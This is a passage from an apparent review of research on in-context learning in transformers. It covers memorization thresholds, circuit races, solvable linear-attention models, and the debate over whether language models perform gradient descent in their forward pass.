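A longer list raises $t^*$ both by making the memorizing predictor more complicated and by reducing its advantage in loss. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term and halving $\Delta L$ would make $t^*$ sixteen times as large. On this account, a network beyond the apparent threshold would also start to memorize if trained long enough, unless the two predictors had become practically identical.

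The formula has three free parameters. The exponent $\alpha$ makes evidence accumulate more slowly than the data, $\beta$ sets how heavily complexity counts, and $\gamma$ scales the loss term. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to networks trained on linear regression, on urns of coloured balls and on a classification problem. They fitted 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks at a time, and repeated this for 72 combinations of problem, network width, prompt length and dimension. The mixture explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions. It also predicted runs and stages of training left out of the fit. Removing any of the three parameters made the match worse.

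The fitted $\beta$ also fell as the feedforward layers became wider. If wider networks penalize complexity less, they should memorize longer lists of tasks, as the wider networks of Park and colleagues did.

The measure of complexity is the weakest part of the account. A program's compressed size need not reflect how hard it is for a transformer to learn the same computation. In three of the classification conditions, the networks memorized short lists of tasks when the formula predicted they would generalize. The researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five in those conditions to get a good fit. Networks trained with a constant learning rate also stopped short of full memorization, which the formula does not predict. Gradually lowering the learning rate made some runs match the prediction, but the effect depended on details of the training schedule.

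### Do the networks keep moving towards memorization?

The disagreement about what happens beyond the threshold comes partly from how the two teams measured distance. Raventós and colleagues defined the threshold by the distance from ridge regression alone. Wurgaft and colleagues used a relative distance, which is 0 if the network behaves like the generalizing predictor and 1 if it behaves like the memorizing one:

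$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d_{\text{gen}} - d_{\text{mem}}}{d_{\text{between}}}\right)$$

Suppose the generalizing and memorizing predictors are 0.20 apart, and training reduces the network's distance to the generalizing predictor from 0.10 to 0.08 and its distance to the memorizing predictor from 0.20 to 0.12. The network is now closer to both, but its relative distance has risen from 0.25 to 0.40. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this pattern in regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks. We should expect this pattern, since training can lower the loss only by bringing the network closer to the memorizing predictor on the training tasks.

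So a network that is getting closer to ridge regression may still be moving towards memorization. But this doesn't mean that every network will eventually memorize. The relative distance rose in runs of 100,000 steps, with far fewer tasks, an eighth of the noise and longer prompts than in the original experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues call it likely that the distance from ridge regression will eventually start to grow for every number of tasks, but this is an extrapolation.

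### Is the behaviour Bayesian after all?

Raventós and colleagues put "non-Bayesian" in their title because a network beyond the threshold does not make the best predictions under the distribution of its training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the question should be under which assumptions a network is Bayesian. A learner whose prior over predictors favors simple ones can rationally prefer the generalizing predictor until the evidence against it is strong enough. They conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian if the network is assumed to prefer simplicity and use data inefficiently.

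This explains why training should produce a predictor that isn't optimal for the training tasks. It does not refute the original claim, which is about Bayesian inference from the training distribution alone, and both sides agree that the network departs from that. The reply attributes part of the Bayesian inference to training rather than to the forward pass, and the strength of the simplicity preference, $\beta$, is estimated by fitting the networks' behaviour.

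The mixture also differs from consistent Bayesian inference because the share $\rho$ depends on the number of training steps and tasks but not on the examples in the prompt. In the earlier case with the stored weights 1 and 3, suppose the prompt shows $1 \to -1$ ten times and $\rho$ is 0.5. The memorizing predictor estimates the weight at 1.00 and ridge regression at −0.98, so the mixture gives 0.01. A Bayesian who considered both hypotheses would drop the memorizing predictor and answer −0.98, since ten such examples are practically impossible under either stored weight. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the mixture only on prompts from training tasks, where this problem rarely arises, and left prompts from new tasks to future work.

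### A race between circuits

The trade-off between loss and complexity can be used to predict which predictor a network resembles, but not how the network changes from one to the other. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the mechanism in two-layer transformers trained on lists of ten-state Markov chains. These networks went through the same four methods that Park and colleagues had identified. The researchers traced the circuit behind each method by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the output changed.

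Inference from transitions relies on the familiar induction head. Retrieval from transitions uses a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first attention layer again gives each position access to the previous state. A feedforward layer then turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda$, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence:

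$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The last feedforward layer, $\psi$, computes the probabilities of the next state, $\hat\pi_n$, from the average $\varphi_n$ and the present state $s_n$. The vector for a pair of states cannot just be the sum of one vector for each state, because the average would then depend only on how often each state occurs, and the information about transitions would be lost.

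The average acts as a task vector like those in language models. When Gibson and colleagues took the vector from a sequence generated by one Markov chain and inserted it into the forward pass on a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain's transition matrix.

The network memorized short lists without ever forming an induction head, but when the list was longer than about 94 chains, it formed one and generalized. Gibson and colleagues attribute this first threshold to a race between memorizing and forming an induction head. The induction head takes about the same time to form however long the list is, whereas memorizing takes longer for longer lists. Whichever circuit first makes useful predictions contributes more to the output and therefore receives a larger share of the later weight updates. The slower circuit then hardly develops, even if it would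 have been better in the end.

Near the threshold, the outcome of such a race should depend on chance. The researchers trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some networks formed an induction head early, others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between.

They also changed how fast each circuit was learned, one at a time. The induction head needs attention to the previous state, and slowing the weight updates for that attention roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the last feedforward layer the identity of the chain, which makes memorizing easier, raised the threshold about tenfold. The first change left both predictors' loss and complexity the same, so the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues could match the higher threshold only if its parameters were refitted. The formula also cannot explain why networks trained on the same list end up in different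 states.

How long an induction head takes to form depends on small regularities in the data. A random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it just came from, which weakly pushes attention towards the previous position. Another weak correlation pushes the second layer towards matching states. For a simplified transformer with eight parameters, not counting those for position, Gibson and colleagues calculated that the head should form after a time proportional to $N/\log N$ for sequences of length $N$. Simulations of this transformer and a less simplified one matched the calculation, but the rule does not fully carry over to the more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings in common use.

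### A limit on storage

For lists longer than 94 chains, the induction head forms first, but many networks still memorize later. Gibson and colleagues measured how long generalization lasted before the training loss fell below what is possible without memorization. This time grew with the length $K$ of the list approximately as

$$\frac{1}{(K_2 - K)^2}$$

and the best fit put $K_2$ at about 7,000 chains. By this rule, generalization lasts four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 144 times as long with 6,500. Beyond 7,000, it would last for ever. The number is an extrapolation, because nobody can watch a network for an infinite time. But an independent estimate, from the declining share of chains that networks had memorized, gave a similar result of about 5,000.

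They suggest that the network can no longer store the chains past this second threshold. To see what limits storage, they built a reduced network with only the task recognition head. The number of chains it could memorize depended little on the layer that encodes pairs of states. That number grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, and it fell to a tenth when they removed one layer from the part that turns the task vector into probabilities. The network can apparently tell the chains apart more easily than it can reproduce all their transition matrices.

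Nguyen and Reddy (2024) had already explained the switch from memorizing tasks to learning new ones as a race between memorizing and generalizing, and Lu and colleagues (2024) had attributed it to a limit on capacity. Because there are two thresholds, each explanation can be right for a different part of the process.

The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found looks more like the storage threshold, because below it networks went back towards memorizing with further training and above it they did not. It also rises with network size, which fits. It rises with task dimension too, which does not fit unless higher dimensions also make memorizing more worthwhile. That is plausible because the two predictors differ more in higher dimensions, but no one has traced the circuits of the regression networks in the same way.

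The reduced network also showed that a task vector isn't necessarily a sign of memorization. A transition matrix for ten states has 100 entries. When the task vector had at least about 100 numbers and the list was very long, the reduced network handled new chains almost as well as exact counting, without an induction head. It had learned to put the observed transitions into the vector. When the list was short, it used the vector to identify a stored chain instead, even if the vector had room for the whole matrix.

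### What solvable models add

For a single layer of linear attention, researchers can calculate the effect of the number of tasks instead of measuring it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) studies such a layer on noiseless linear regression, with a different task in each of $P$ training prompts. In $D$ dimensions, the layer's prediction is a linear function of $D(D+1)$ combined weights, so training the layer is itself a linear regression in which each prompt supplies one equation. With fewer prompts than combined weights, and no penalty on large weights, the layer can fit every training answer exactly without finding a rule that works for new tasks.

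The model also shows how training proceeds. Along each axis of the training data's covariance matrix, the layer's weight $z_i$ follows

$$z_i(t) = e^{-\Lambda_i t}z_i(0) + \big(1 - e^{-\Lambda_i t}\big)\frac{b_i}{\Lambda_i}$$

where $\Lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue for that axis, and $b_i$ measures how strongly the answers depend on it. Axes with large eigenvalues settle quickly. Without a penalty on large weights, an axis with an eigenvalue of zero keeps its initial weight for ever, because the training prompts contain no information about it. In a simplified version with $D^2$ weights, half of the eigenvalues are zero when there are half as many prompts as weights. When the numbers are equal, many eigenvalues are close to zero, and the layer learns the corresponding axes extremely slowly.

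Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026), in *In-context classification*, analyse linear attention for problems with yes-or-no answers. The layer outputs the log-odds of "yes", which for a new prompt behave like

$$R = a_1 C\, G + G'\sqrt{\frac{a_2}{2r} + (a_2 - a_1^2)\,C^2}$$

Here $G$ is the signal, $G'$ is random noise, $C$ is a constant, and $r$ is the number of examples in the prompt per dimension. The values $a_1$ and $a_2$ depend on the training. Of the two terms under the root, $a_2/2r$ comes from the prompt and vanishes as the prompt gets longer. The other term measures how unevenly the layer treats different directions when it has been trained on too few prompts. Adding examples to the new prompt can't remove this error, and the number of training prompts needed to reduce it grows with the square of the dimension. The derivation relies on methods from statistical physics and some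 unproved assumptions, but simulations closely matched the formula.

In both models every training prompt has its own task, so they can't separate the number of tasks from the amount of data. If each task recurs in many prompts, fewer tasks are enough. In the simplified version of Bai and Huang, the prediction is linear in the task's weight vector $w$, so the average loss depends on the training tasks only through

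$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} w^{(i)}w^{(i)\top}$$

where $M$ is the number of tasks. Once there are many more tasks than dimensions, this matrix is close to the one for the whole class, and the layer behaves almost as if it had been trained on unlimited tasks.

The same matrix determines how well training tasks must match test tasks. Suppose all training tasks in two dimensions lie along the first axis. The layer then learns to ignore the second axis, and it predicts roughly zero for a new task along that axis, however many examples the prompt contains. Even a short list of training tasks avoids this problem if it covers all directions evenly.

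This layer therefore also cannot store a list of individual tasks. It can overfit its training prompts, but training can favor a generalizing predictor over a memorizing one, or the reverse, only in a network that can represent both. This may be why the numbers are so different. In 32 dimensions, the layer has 1,056 relevant weights, whereas the deep networks of Raventós and colleagues needed about 65,000 tasks, each repeated in many prompts. The number of tasks those networks needed also grew in proportion to the dimension, not to its square.

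### How many tasks are there in a text corpus?

The thresholds measured in small transformers vary widely, even between similar problems.

| Training tasks | Network | Number of tasks at the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Linear functions, 8 dimensions | Small network of Raventós and colleagues | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Linear functions, 8 dimensions | Their main network | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Markov chains, 10 states | Standard network of Park and colleagues | about 64 |
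| Markov chains, 10 states | The same with vectors four times as wide | about 1,024 |
| Markov chains, 10 states | Network of Gibson and colleagues, start of generalization | about 94 |
| Markov chains, 10 states | The same network, end of memorization (extrapolated) | about 7,000 |

Applying any of these numbers to a language model would require counting the tasks in its training text, and it is unclear what counts as one task. Translation from French to English could be one task, or a separate task for each subject, style or even word. In the regression experiments, a task is whatever stays fixed within a prompt and varies between prompts, but a page of text has many such properties, including its language, author, topic and format. Tasks in text also overlap, and some occur millions of times more often than others, while the experiments used every task on the list equally often.

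A language model may have no single threshold, because some tasks are more common than others in its training data. Gibson and colleagues found that networks trained on long lists of chains memorized some but not others. A language model might likewise memorize common tasks and use general methods for rare ones, although the experiments on small models don't test this directly.

Measuring a threshold in the sense of Raventós and colleagues would also require adding training data without adding tasks, then checking whether the model got better or worse at tasks it wasn't trained on. This is hard with ordinary text, where more data almost always brings new tasks. The written instructions and answers that companies use to fine-tune language models would be easier to work with because their tasks are labeled, but something would still have to replace ridge regression as the standard of comparison.

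The effect of model size is just as hard to extrapolate to large language models. In experiments by Park and colleagues, wider networks memorized more, which suggests that larger language models need more varied text to keep learning new tasks from their prompts. But Park and colleagues note that Kirsch and colleagues (2022) found the opposite on another synthetic problem, where wider networks learned to handle new tasks sooner.

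## Does training on text produce gradient descent in context?

Small models can explain language models only if both learn in context by a similar mechanism. Shen and colleagues separate two claims about gradient descent. The existence claim is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The training claim is that training on text produces such weights. They state the training claim for every model trained on text and every well-defined task, and concede that this may be too strong.

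Von Oswald and colleagues proved the existence claim for linear regression by writing down weights that carry out gradient descent. They also trained layers on regression problems alone and showed that training can find such weights. Both results give little evidence about training on text. Suitable weights also exist for rival algorithms such as Newton's method, and a network trained on text lowers its loss by learning grammar, facts, style and much else, so evidence for the training claim has to come from networks trained on text.

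### Attention rewritten as a weight update

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) claims that GPT models, which are trained on text, learn in context through implicit fine-tuning, in which the examples in the prompt affect the model as if it had taken gradient steps on them.

Their argument concerns a single attention head without the softmax. Let $X'$ hold the tokens of the examples and $X$ those of the new question. For a query $q$, the head computes

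$$W_V X (W_K X)^\top q + W_V X'(W_K X')^\top q = (W_0 + \Delta W)\,q, \qquad \Delta W = \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top$$

where $W_0$ is the matrix the head would apply without any examples. A gradient step on a linear layer changes the layer's matrix by a sum of the same form, $\sum_i e_i x_i^\top$, where $e_i$ is the error signal for example $i$. Dai and colleagues therefore call the value vectors $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients".

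The algebra is correct, but it holds for any value and key matrices, even random ones. In gradient descent, $e_i$ must move the prediction towards the right output. Take the example $2 \to 6$ and a current weight of 1. The prediction of 2 is too low, so a gradient step raises the weight. A head whose matrices turned this example into the value −1 and the key 2 would lower the weight by 2, and this would still be an update under the formula. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues avoids this problem because it sets the values equal to the errors.

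The support for implicit fine-tuning must therefore come from experiments. Dai and colleagues gave two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, up to 32 examples from each of six classification data sets, most of them about sentiment. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models on the same examples in the same order, taking one step per example and changing only the key and value matrices. Averaged over the data sets, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 55% to 64%, while putting the examples in the prompt raised it to over 75%.

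Of the questions each model answered correctly only after fine-tuning, the smaller model also got 86% right when given examples in the prompt instead, and the larger one 89%. This overlap is weaker evidence that the two methods work alike than it appears. On SST2, which labels sentences as positive or negative, the smaller model's overlap was 92%, no higher than the 93% of all questions it answered correctly with examples in its prompt. On SST5, which has five labels, the overlap was 67% and the accuracy 45%, so the two methods tended to succeed on the same questions. Any two methods that learn the task would probably do so, since some questions are easier than others.

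Dai and colleagues also measured how the examples changed the output of each attention layer, how fine-tuning changed it, and how closely the two changes agreed in direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one, compared with almost zero for random changes. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a critique on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, objects that random changes are too easy a baseline. Random changes usually make a model worse, and two changes that both improve it may resemble each other whatever produced them. The critique also notes that Dai and colleagues built several of the similarities they list into the fine-tuning themselves, including the order of the examples and the restriction to keys and values.

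### Untrained networks with similar scores

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the smaller model and found a flaw in the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length one before computing the changes. Let $z$ be the output without examples, and suppose that in-context learning turns it into $z + r$ and fine-tuning turns it into $z + r'$. Suppose also that $r$ and $r'$ are unrelated random vectors, at right angles to each other and to $z$, with squared length $3\|z\|^2$. Both new outputs then have length $2\|z\|$, and the measured changes are

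$$\frac{z+r}{2\|z\|} - \frac{z}{\|z\|} = \frac{r-z}{2\|z\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r'-z}{2\|z\|}$$

Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is $\|z\|^2/(2\|z\|\cdot 2\|z\|) = 1/4$. Two unrelated changes would therefore score higher than the GPT models' average. Without the scaling, $z$ cancels and the similarity is zero. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the model's average score fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

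Deutch and colleagues made a similar correction to a second measure, which compares attention weights. Dai and colleagues had compared the weights themselves, which are partly alike because both sets come from the same model, so Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the weights instead.

Their most informative baseline was a network with random weights, which cannot learn in context. They also tested a network that kept only the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output) and the normalization layers. The table shows averages over five of the data sets.

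| Network | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalization trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Training made no difference to the similarity scores for attention outputs, so the similarity there can't be a sign of learned gradient descent. The trained network scored somewhat higher on attention weights, though not on every data set. Deutch and colleagues' statement that untrained networks score at least as well therefore fits the results for attention outputs better than those for attention weights.

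Deutch and colleagues also identified a reason why a forward pass shouldn't resemble ordinary fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on the error at the end of the network, and therefore on all the layers above it. During a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. They designed a variant of gradient descent that respects this limit. It converts each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token and uses the error of that prediction to update that layer alone. The similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights. These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that the variant did better only because its updates were larger.

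Their results count against the idea that a language model fine-tunes itself in its forward pass. Dai and colleagues meant this as gradient descent on the transformer's own weights. The results do not bear on the hypothesis of von Oswald and colleagues, which concerns the gradient for the weight vector of a linear rule, a gradient with a simple formula. Deutch and colleagues mention a construction by Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) in which a transformer trains a smaller transformer during its forward pass, but they know of no evidence that real models do this.

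### What would the inner model be?

The Alignment Forum critique also covers the small-model experiments. It accepts the match with gradient descent for a single layer of linear attention, but treats any cosine similarity below 1 in softmax or deeper networks as a failure. That standard is too strict, since a network could run gradient descent approximately.

It also casts doubt on GD++, the variant that von Oswald and colleagues fitted to deeper networks, because an extra adjustable parameter makes a match easier to find. It raises the question of why training would produce GD++ in two-layer networks but not in one-layer networks if GD++ is better. The reason is that GD++ changes the inputs to improve the next gradient step, and a one-layer network has no next step.

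Its main objection is harder to answer. In a regression prompt, the examples supply everything a learner needs to know about the task. But a language model that receives several questions about capitals, each with its answer, and then "What is the capital of Germany?" already knows that the answer is Berlin. Without the examples, the question could just as well be the start of a list of quiz questions. The examples tell the model what kind of continuation to produce. To do this by gradient descent, the model would have to go through four steps:

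- build an inner model and a loss from the text of the examples
- improve the inner model layer by layer
- apply it to the new question
- turn the result back into words

For regression, von Oswald and colleagues specify the inner model and the loss themselves, and the data are already numbers. No one has said what the inner model or the loss would be for a question about capital cities.

Von Oswald replied to a similar point in the comments on another Alignment Forum post, *paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*. He wrote that he tries to claim the result only for the simple problems in the paper, and that he was looking for a way to test the hypothesis in pretrained models. Another commenter observed that the loss is fixed in the small networks' weights. They take gradient steps on the squared error and could not switch to another loss, such as the absolute error, if a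 prompt required it. If language models work out from the prompt what counts as a good answer, a fixed loss cannot explain how they do so.

### Tests on LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues tested the training claim on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. They began by comparing its matrices with those in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. LLaMA-7B represents each token by 4,096 numbers. If inputs and outputs both have this size, the construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and about 75% of those in the value matrix. Shen and colleagues found that far fewer entries in LLaMA's matrices were close to zero.

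This comparison is not strong evidence, because many matrices without zeros do the same job. Attention scores depend only on the product $W_K^\top W_Q$. If we multiply both matrices by the same rotation $R$, the product stays the same,

$$(RW_K)^\top (RW_Q) = W_K^\top R^\top R\, W_Q = W_K^\top W_Q$$

but most of the zeros disappear. Training has no reason to prefer the version with the zeros. A similar problem affects another of their observations. Between steps 310,000 and 380,000 of its training, the weights of the language model GPT-J kept changing while its accuracy with examples in the prompt hardly moved. Shen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning doesn't depend on one specific set of weights. That is right, but weights can also change without changing the algorithm they carry out.

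Their argument from the order of the examples is better. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the gradients of all examples before it takes a step, so their order doesn't matter. If in-context learning were equivalent to it, the order of examples in a prompt wouldn't matter either. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders and measured how much the next-token probabilities varied. They then fine-tuned the model on the examples in the same ten orders. The probabilities varied much more with examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning updated the weights after every few examples. Qwen-7B and GPT-J gave similar results.

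Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on order if it processes the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiments. Take the examples $(1,0) \to 1$ and $(1,1) \to 1$, a starting weight vector of zero and a step size of 0.5. One step on each example, in this order, gives the weights $(0.75, 0.25)$, which predict 0.25 for the new input $(0,1)$. The reverse order gives $(0.75, 0.5)$, which predict 0.5. After many passes, the weights converge to $(1, 0)$ in either order, and the prediction converges to 0.

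The number of passes therefore matters. Shen and colleagues used up to 200 and took measurements every 20. They found that fine-tuning became less sensitive to order with more passes, as in the example. They did not measure its sensitivity after a single pass, which would have been the fair comparison with a model that reads its prompt once.

A GPT-style model might depend on the order of its examples even if it runs gradient descent, because each example can attend only to earlier ones. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, this restriction turns the construction for gradient descent into online gradient descent with a constant step size, which need not reach the best solution. Order effects therefore rule out gradient descent on all examples at once. They are compatible with online gradient descent but don't support it, since a model could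 depend on order for many other reasons.

In their last test, Shen and colleagues compared the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning on four data sets, with one to eight examples. They measured accuracy and, in two ways, how well the ten most likely next tokens agreed. In-context learning was usually more accurate, and it improved faster with more examples. Reordering the examples changed its most likely tokens less than switching to the fine-tuned model did. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached accuracies between 36% and 49%. It needed 512 to reach 65% to 75%, which they describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer. The gap between the two methods was about as large in GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, as in LLaMA-7B.

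These results make it very unlikely that in-context learning is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence against an inner model. Shen and colleagues could not search all possible parts of LLaMA for one, so they fine-tuned the value matrix of a single layer, either in the middle or near the end. They chose the value matrix because the construction stores the inner model's starting weights there. But their fine-tuning minimized the error in the final word, while the construction's inner model minimizes a squared error among the examples' activations. A language model could in principle minimize that squared error and still fail their test. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

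### How text differs from regression prompts

Training on text may reward in-context learning even if it does not reward gradient descent directly. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied the training data of small transformers to find which properties lead to in-context learning. It emerged when the data were bursty, which means that an item tends to occur several times in quick succession and then not for a long time, as a character's name does in a novel. It also helped if the data contained many rare classes and if an item's meaning could change from one sequence to the next.

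Each of these properties favours learning from the context over learning in the weights. A rare name isn't worth storing in the weights, but once it has occurred on a page it is likely to occur there again. A word like "she" refers to different people in different stories, so a network has to use the context to work out who is meant. Common words with fixed meanings favour learning in the weights, because a network can learn them once. Chan and colleagues found that both kinds of learning could coexist in one network if the frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. Word frequencies in natural language are skewed in this way. Recurrent networks, which have no attention, did not learn in context from the same data.

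Regression prompts usually have none of this structure. Every task is equally common, and each input is independent of the one before. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, dropped the assumption of independence while keeping the problem simple enough to solve. They studied linear attention on linear regression with correlated inputs. If the new input is independent of the examples, $\ell$ correlated examples are worth only as much as

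$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the noise, and $k_2$ is the sum of an example's squared correlations with all examples in the prompt, itself included, averaged over the examples. Without correlations, $k_2$ is 1 and nothing is lost. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 at a distance of two, and so on, and the noise variance is 0.25. In a long prompt, $k_2$ is then about 1.67, and the prompt is worth one about two-thirds as long. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, it is worth one about an eighth as long. The formula does not hold when correlations extend across much of the prompt, as a topic does in an article.

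When the new input is also correlated with the examples, the error falls because the most recent examples resemble the new input. Linear attention gained only a little from this, while softmax attention, which can concentrate on the most informative examples, gained much more. Linear attention, which matches gradient descent most closely, therefore makes the least use of a regularity that is common in text.

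A network processing text can also often get the same information from either its weights or the context, which is not possible in regression prompts with new tasks. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, tested how training shifts the balance between these two sources. They trained models with 20 to 750 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, divided into windows of different lengths. Accuracy on language understanding and on multiple-choice questions rose with window length up to about 2,048 tokens and then fell. Their explanation is that a model with more context has less need to store information in its weights.

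Window length changes other things too, so their fine-tuning experiment provides cleaner evidence. They trained Qwen3 models on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents, and varied how many came from the question's subject. Models trained with a larger share of relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer. They did worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer.

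Uzunoglu and colleagues looked for the same effect in small models trained on synthetic tasks. At test time, they gave the models either correct examples or examples that consistently followed a wrong rule. For simple operations on bits and strings, models trained with more examples per prompt relied more on the test examples, whether correct or not. For arithmetic modulo 10, the number of examples made no difference, and for a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed amount, it mattered only at the longest context. They concluded that a network comes to depend on its context when the solution there is simpler than the one in its weights. In the regression experiments with unlimited tasks, a network can find the solution only in the context.

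### In-context learning during training

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked how in-context learning develops in language models, using a task that separates copying from combining. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words: "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. After examples of "small one", "small many" and "big one", the model must give the form for "big many wug". Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". A model that copies from the most similar example, "big one zud = zud-or-um", answers "wug-or-um". Every prompt has new words and endings, so a model can't have memorized the answer.

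Of 17 models, six clearly favored the copied answer, eight favored the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not determine which answer a model favored, since Pythia-12B copied while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly.

To see how this changes during training, Yang and colleagues took saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, blocked attention from the answer to one part of the prompt at a time, and measured how far the model's preference shifted. Early in training, the ending in the closest example mattered most. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested word ("many" in the example above) became more important. The model chose among four answers with better than chance accuracy only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and began to write the correct form without a list of candidates at about 3.6 trillion. Some other models developed in the same order, but most of the 16 training runs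 the team examined never reached reliable accuracy.

The order in which attention shifted and accuracy rose depended on how the model was trained. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, accuracy rose either before attention shifted or at the same time. This is a reason not to infer how language models acquire in-context learning from small models trained with the in-context objective.

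They also continued training SmolLM2-1.7B to compare synthetic and ordinary text. In one run, they replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents that defined endings and then asked for combinations. After 50 million tokens, the probability of the copied answer relative to the correct one had fallen from 0.82 to almost zero. By the end, the model nearly always produced the correct form. Training on a billion tokens that included real passages defining a term and later using it did not have this effect.

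The improvement was confined to tasks close to those the model had practised. Five larger models trained on similar synthetic documents did not improve overall on other tests of combining rules, and two got worse on one of the tests. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on a different kind of data, real passages rewritten as exercises that each defined a label, term or rule and asked a question about it. Accuracy on classification with made-up labels rose by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 percentage points on three data sets, but the model did no better at combining endings. If this pattern holds more widely, training a network on regression prompts should teach it to solve those prompts and little else.

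### What a decisive test would measure

None of these experiments shows directly whether a language model runs gradient descent on an inner model. To test this directly, researchers would first have to state what the inner model is. Before looking at the language model's answers, they would need to locate the features $m(x_i)$ it computes for each example and the error $e_i$ that remains at a given layer. The task should be new to the language model, because a model that recognizes a task doesn't need to learn it.

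The next step would be to change the error for one example by a small amount $\delta$ and observe the prediction for the new input. If the following layer takes a gradient step, the prediction should change by

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\,\delta\; m(x_i)^\top m(x_{\text{query}})$$

Researchers could estimate the step size from some prompts and check the formula on others. Later layers should then reduce the disturbance, and the rate should distinguish plain gradient descent from faster methods.

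An example that the inner model already predicts correctly might best distinguish gradient descent from a head that copies or averages outputs. The example's error is zero, so it contributes nothing to the next gradient step, but the head would still use it. This difference appears only after the first step, because an inner model that starts from zero has errors equal to the outputs.

Untrained networks scored well on Dai and colleagues' measures, so the test must be one that untrained networks fail. Repeating it on versions of a model saved during training would show whether the mechanism appears at the same time as in-context learning. These experiments require access to the model's activations, and therefore a model with public weights.

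The recent studies of language models have addressed other questions. Yang and colleagues blocked parts of the prompt to find out which ones control the answer. They did not test whether the answer responds to an error as a gradient step would. *The Illusion of Replacement*, published in August 2026, cites evidence that language models do arithmetic with many memorized rules of thumb. This makes it less likely that they use a single algorithm, but models mostly learn arithmetic during training, so the evidence can't settle how they learn from examples in a prompt.

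## Do language models learn new functions from their prompts?

A language model can complete a few-shot prompt correctly without learning anything new from it. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", it only has to recognize a task it knows from training, and a task vector that identifies that task would be enough. Garg and colleagues' network could not rely on recognition, because each test prompt had a new weight vector. In Bayesian terms, a model recognizes a task by choosing from a list, as the memorizing predictor does, and learns one by considering a whole function class, as the generalizing predictor does. In 2023, when researchers were already arguing over whether language models learn from the labels in a prompt at all, Pan and colleagues set out to separate the two abilities in these models.

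### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) started the argument in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the answers in models' prompts with random ones. A prompt for sentiment analysis, for example, contains film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and they chose each of these labels at random. A learner that relied on the examples alone would do no better than guessing.

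The experiments covered six language models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 data sets with 16 examples per prompt. Nearly all models scored between 0 and 5 percentage points lower with random labels. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the input. Prompts that contained only inputs or only labels were hardly better than prompts with no examples. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly indicate the kind of input text, the possible labels and the answer format. They say the models do not learn new tasks from a prompt under a strict definition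 of learning.

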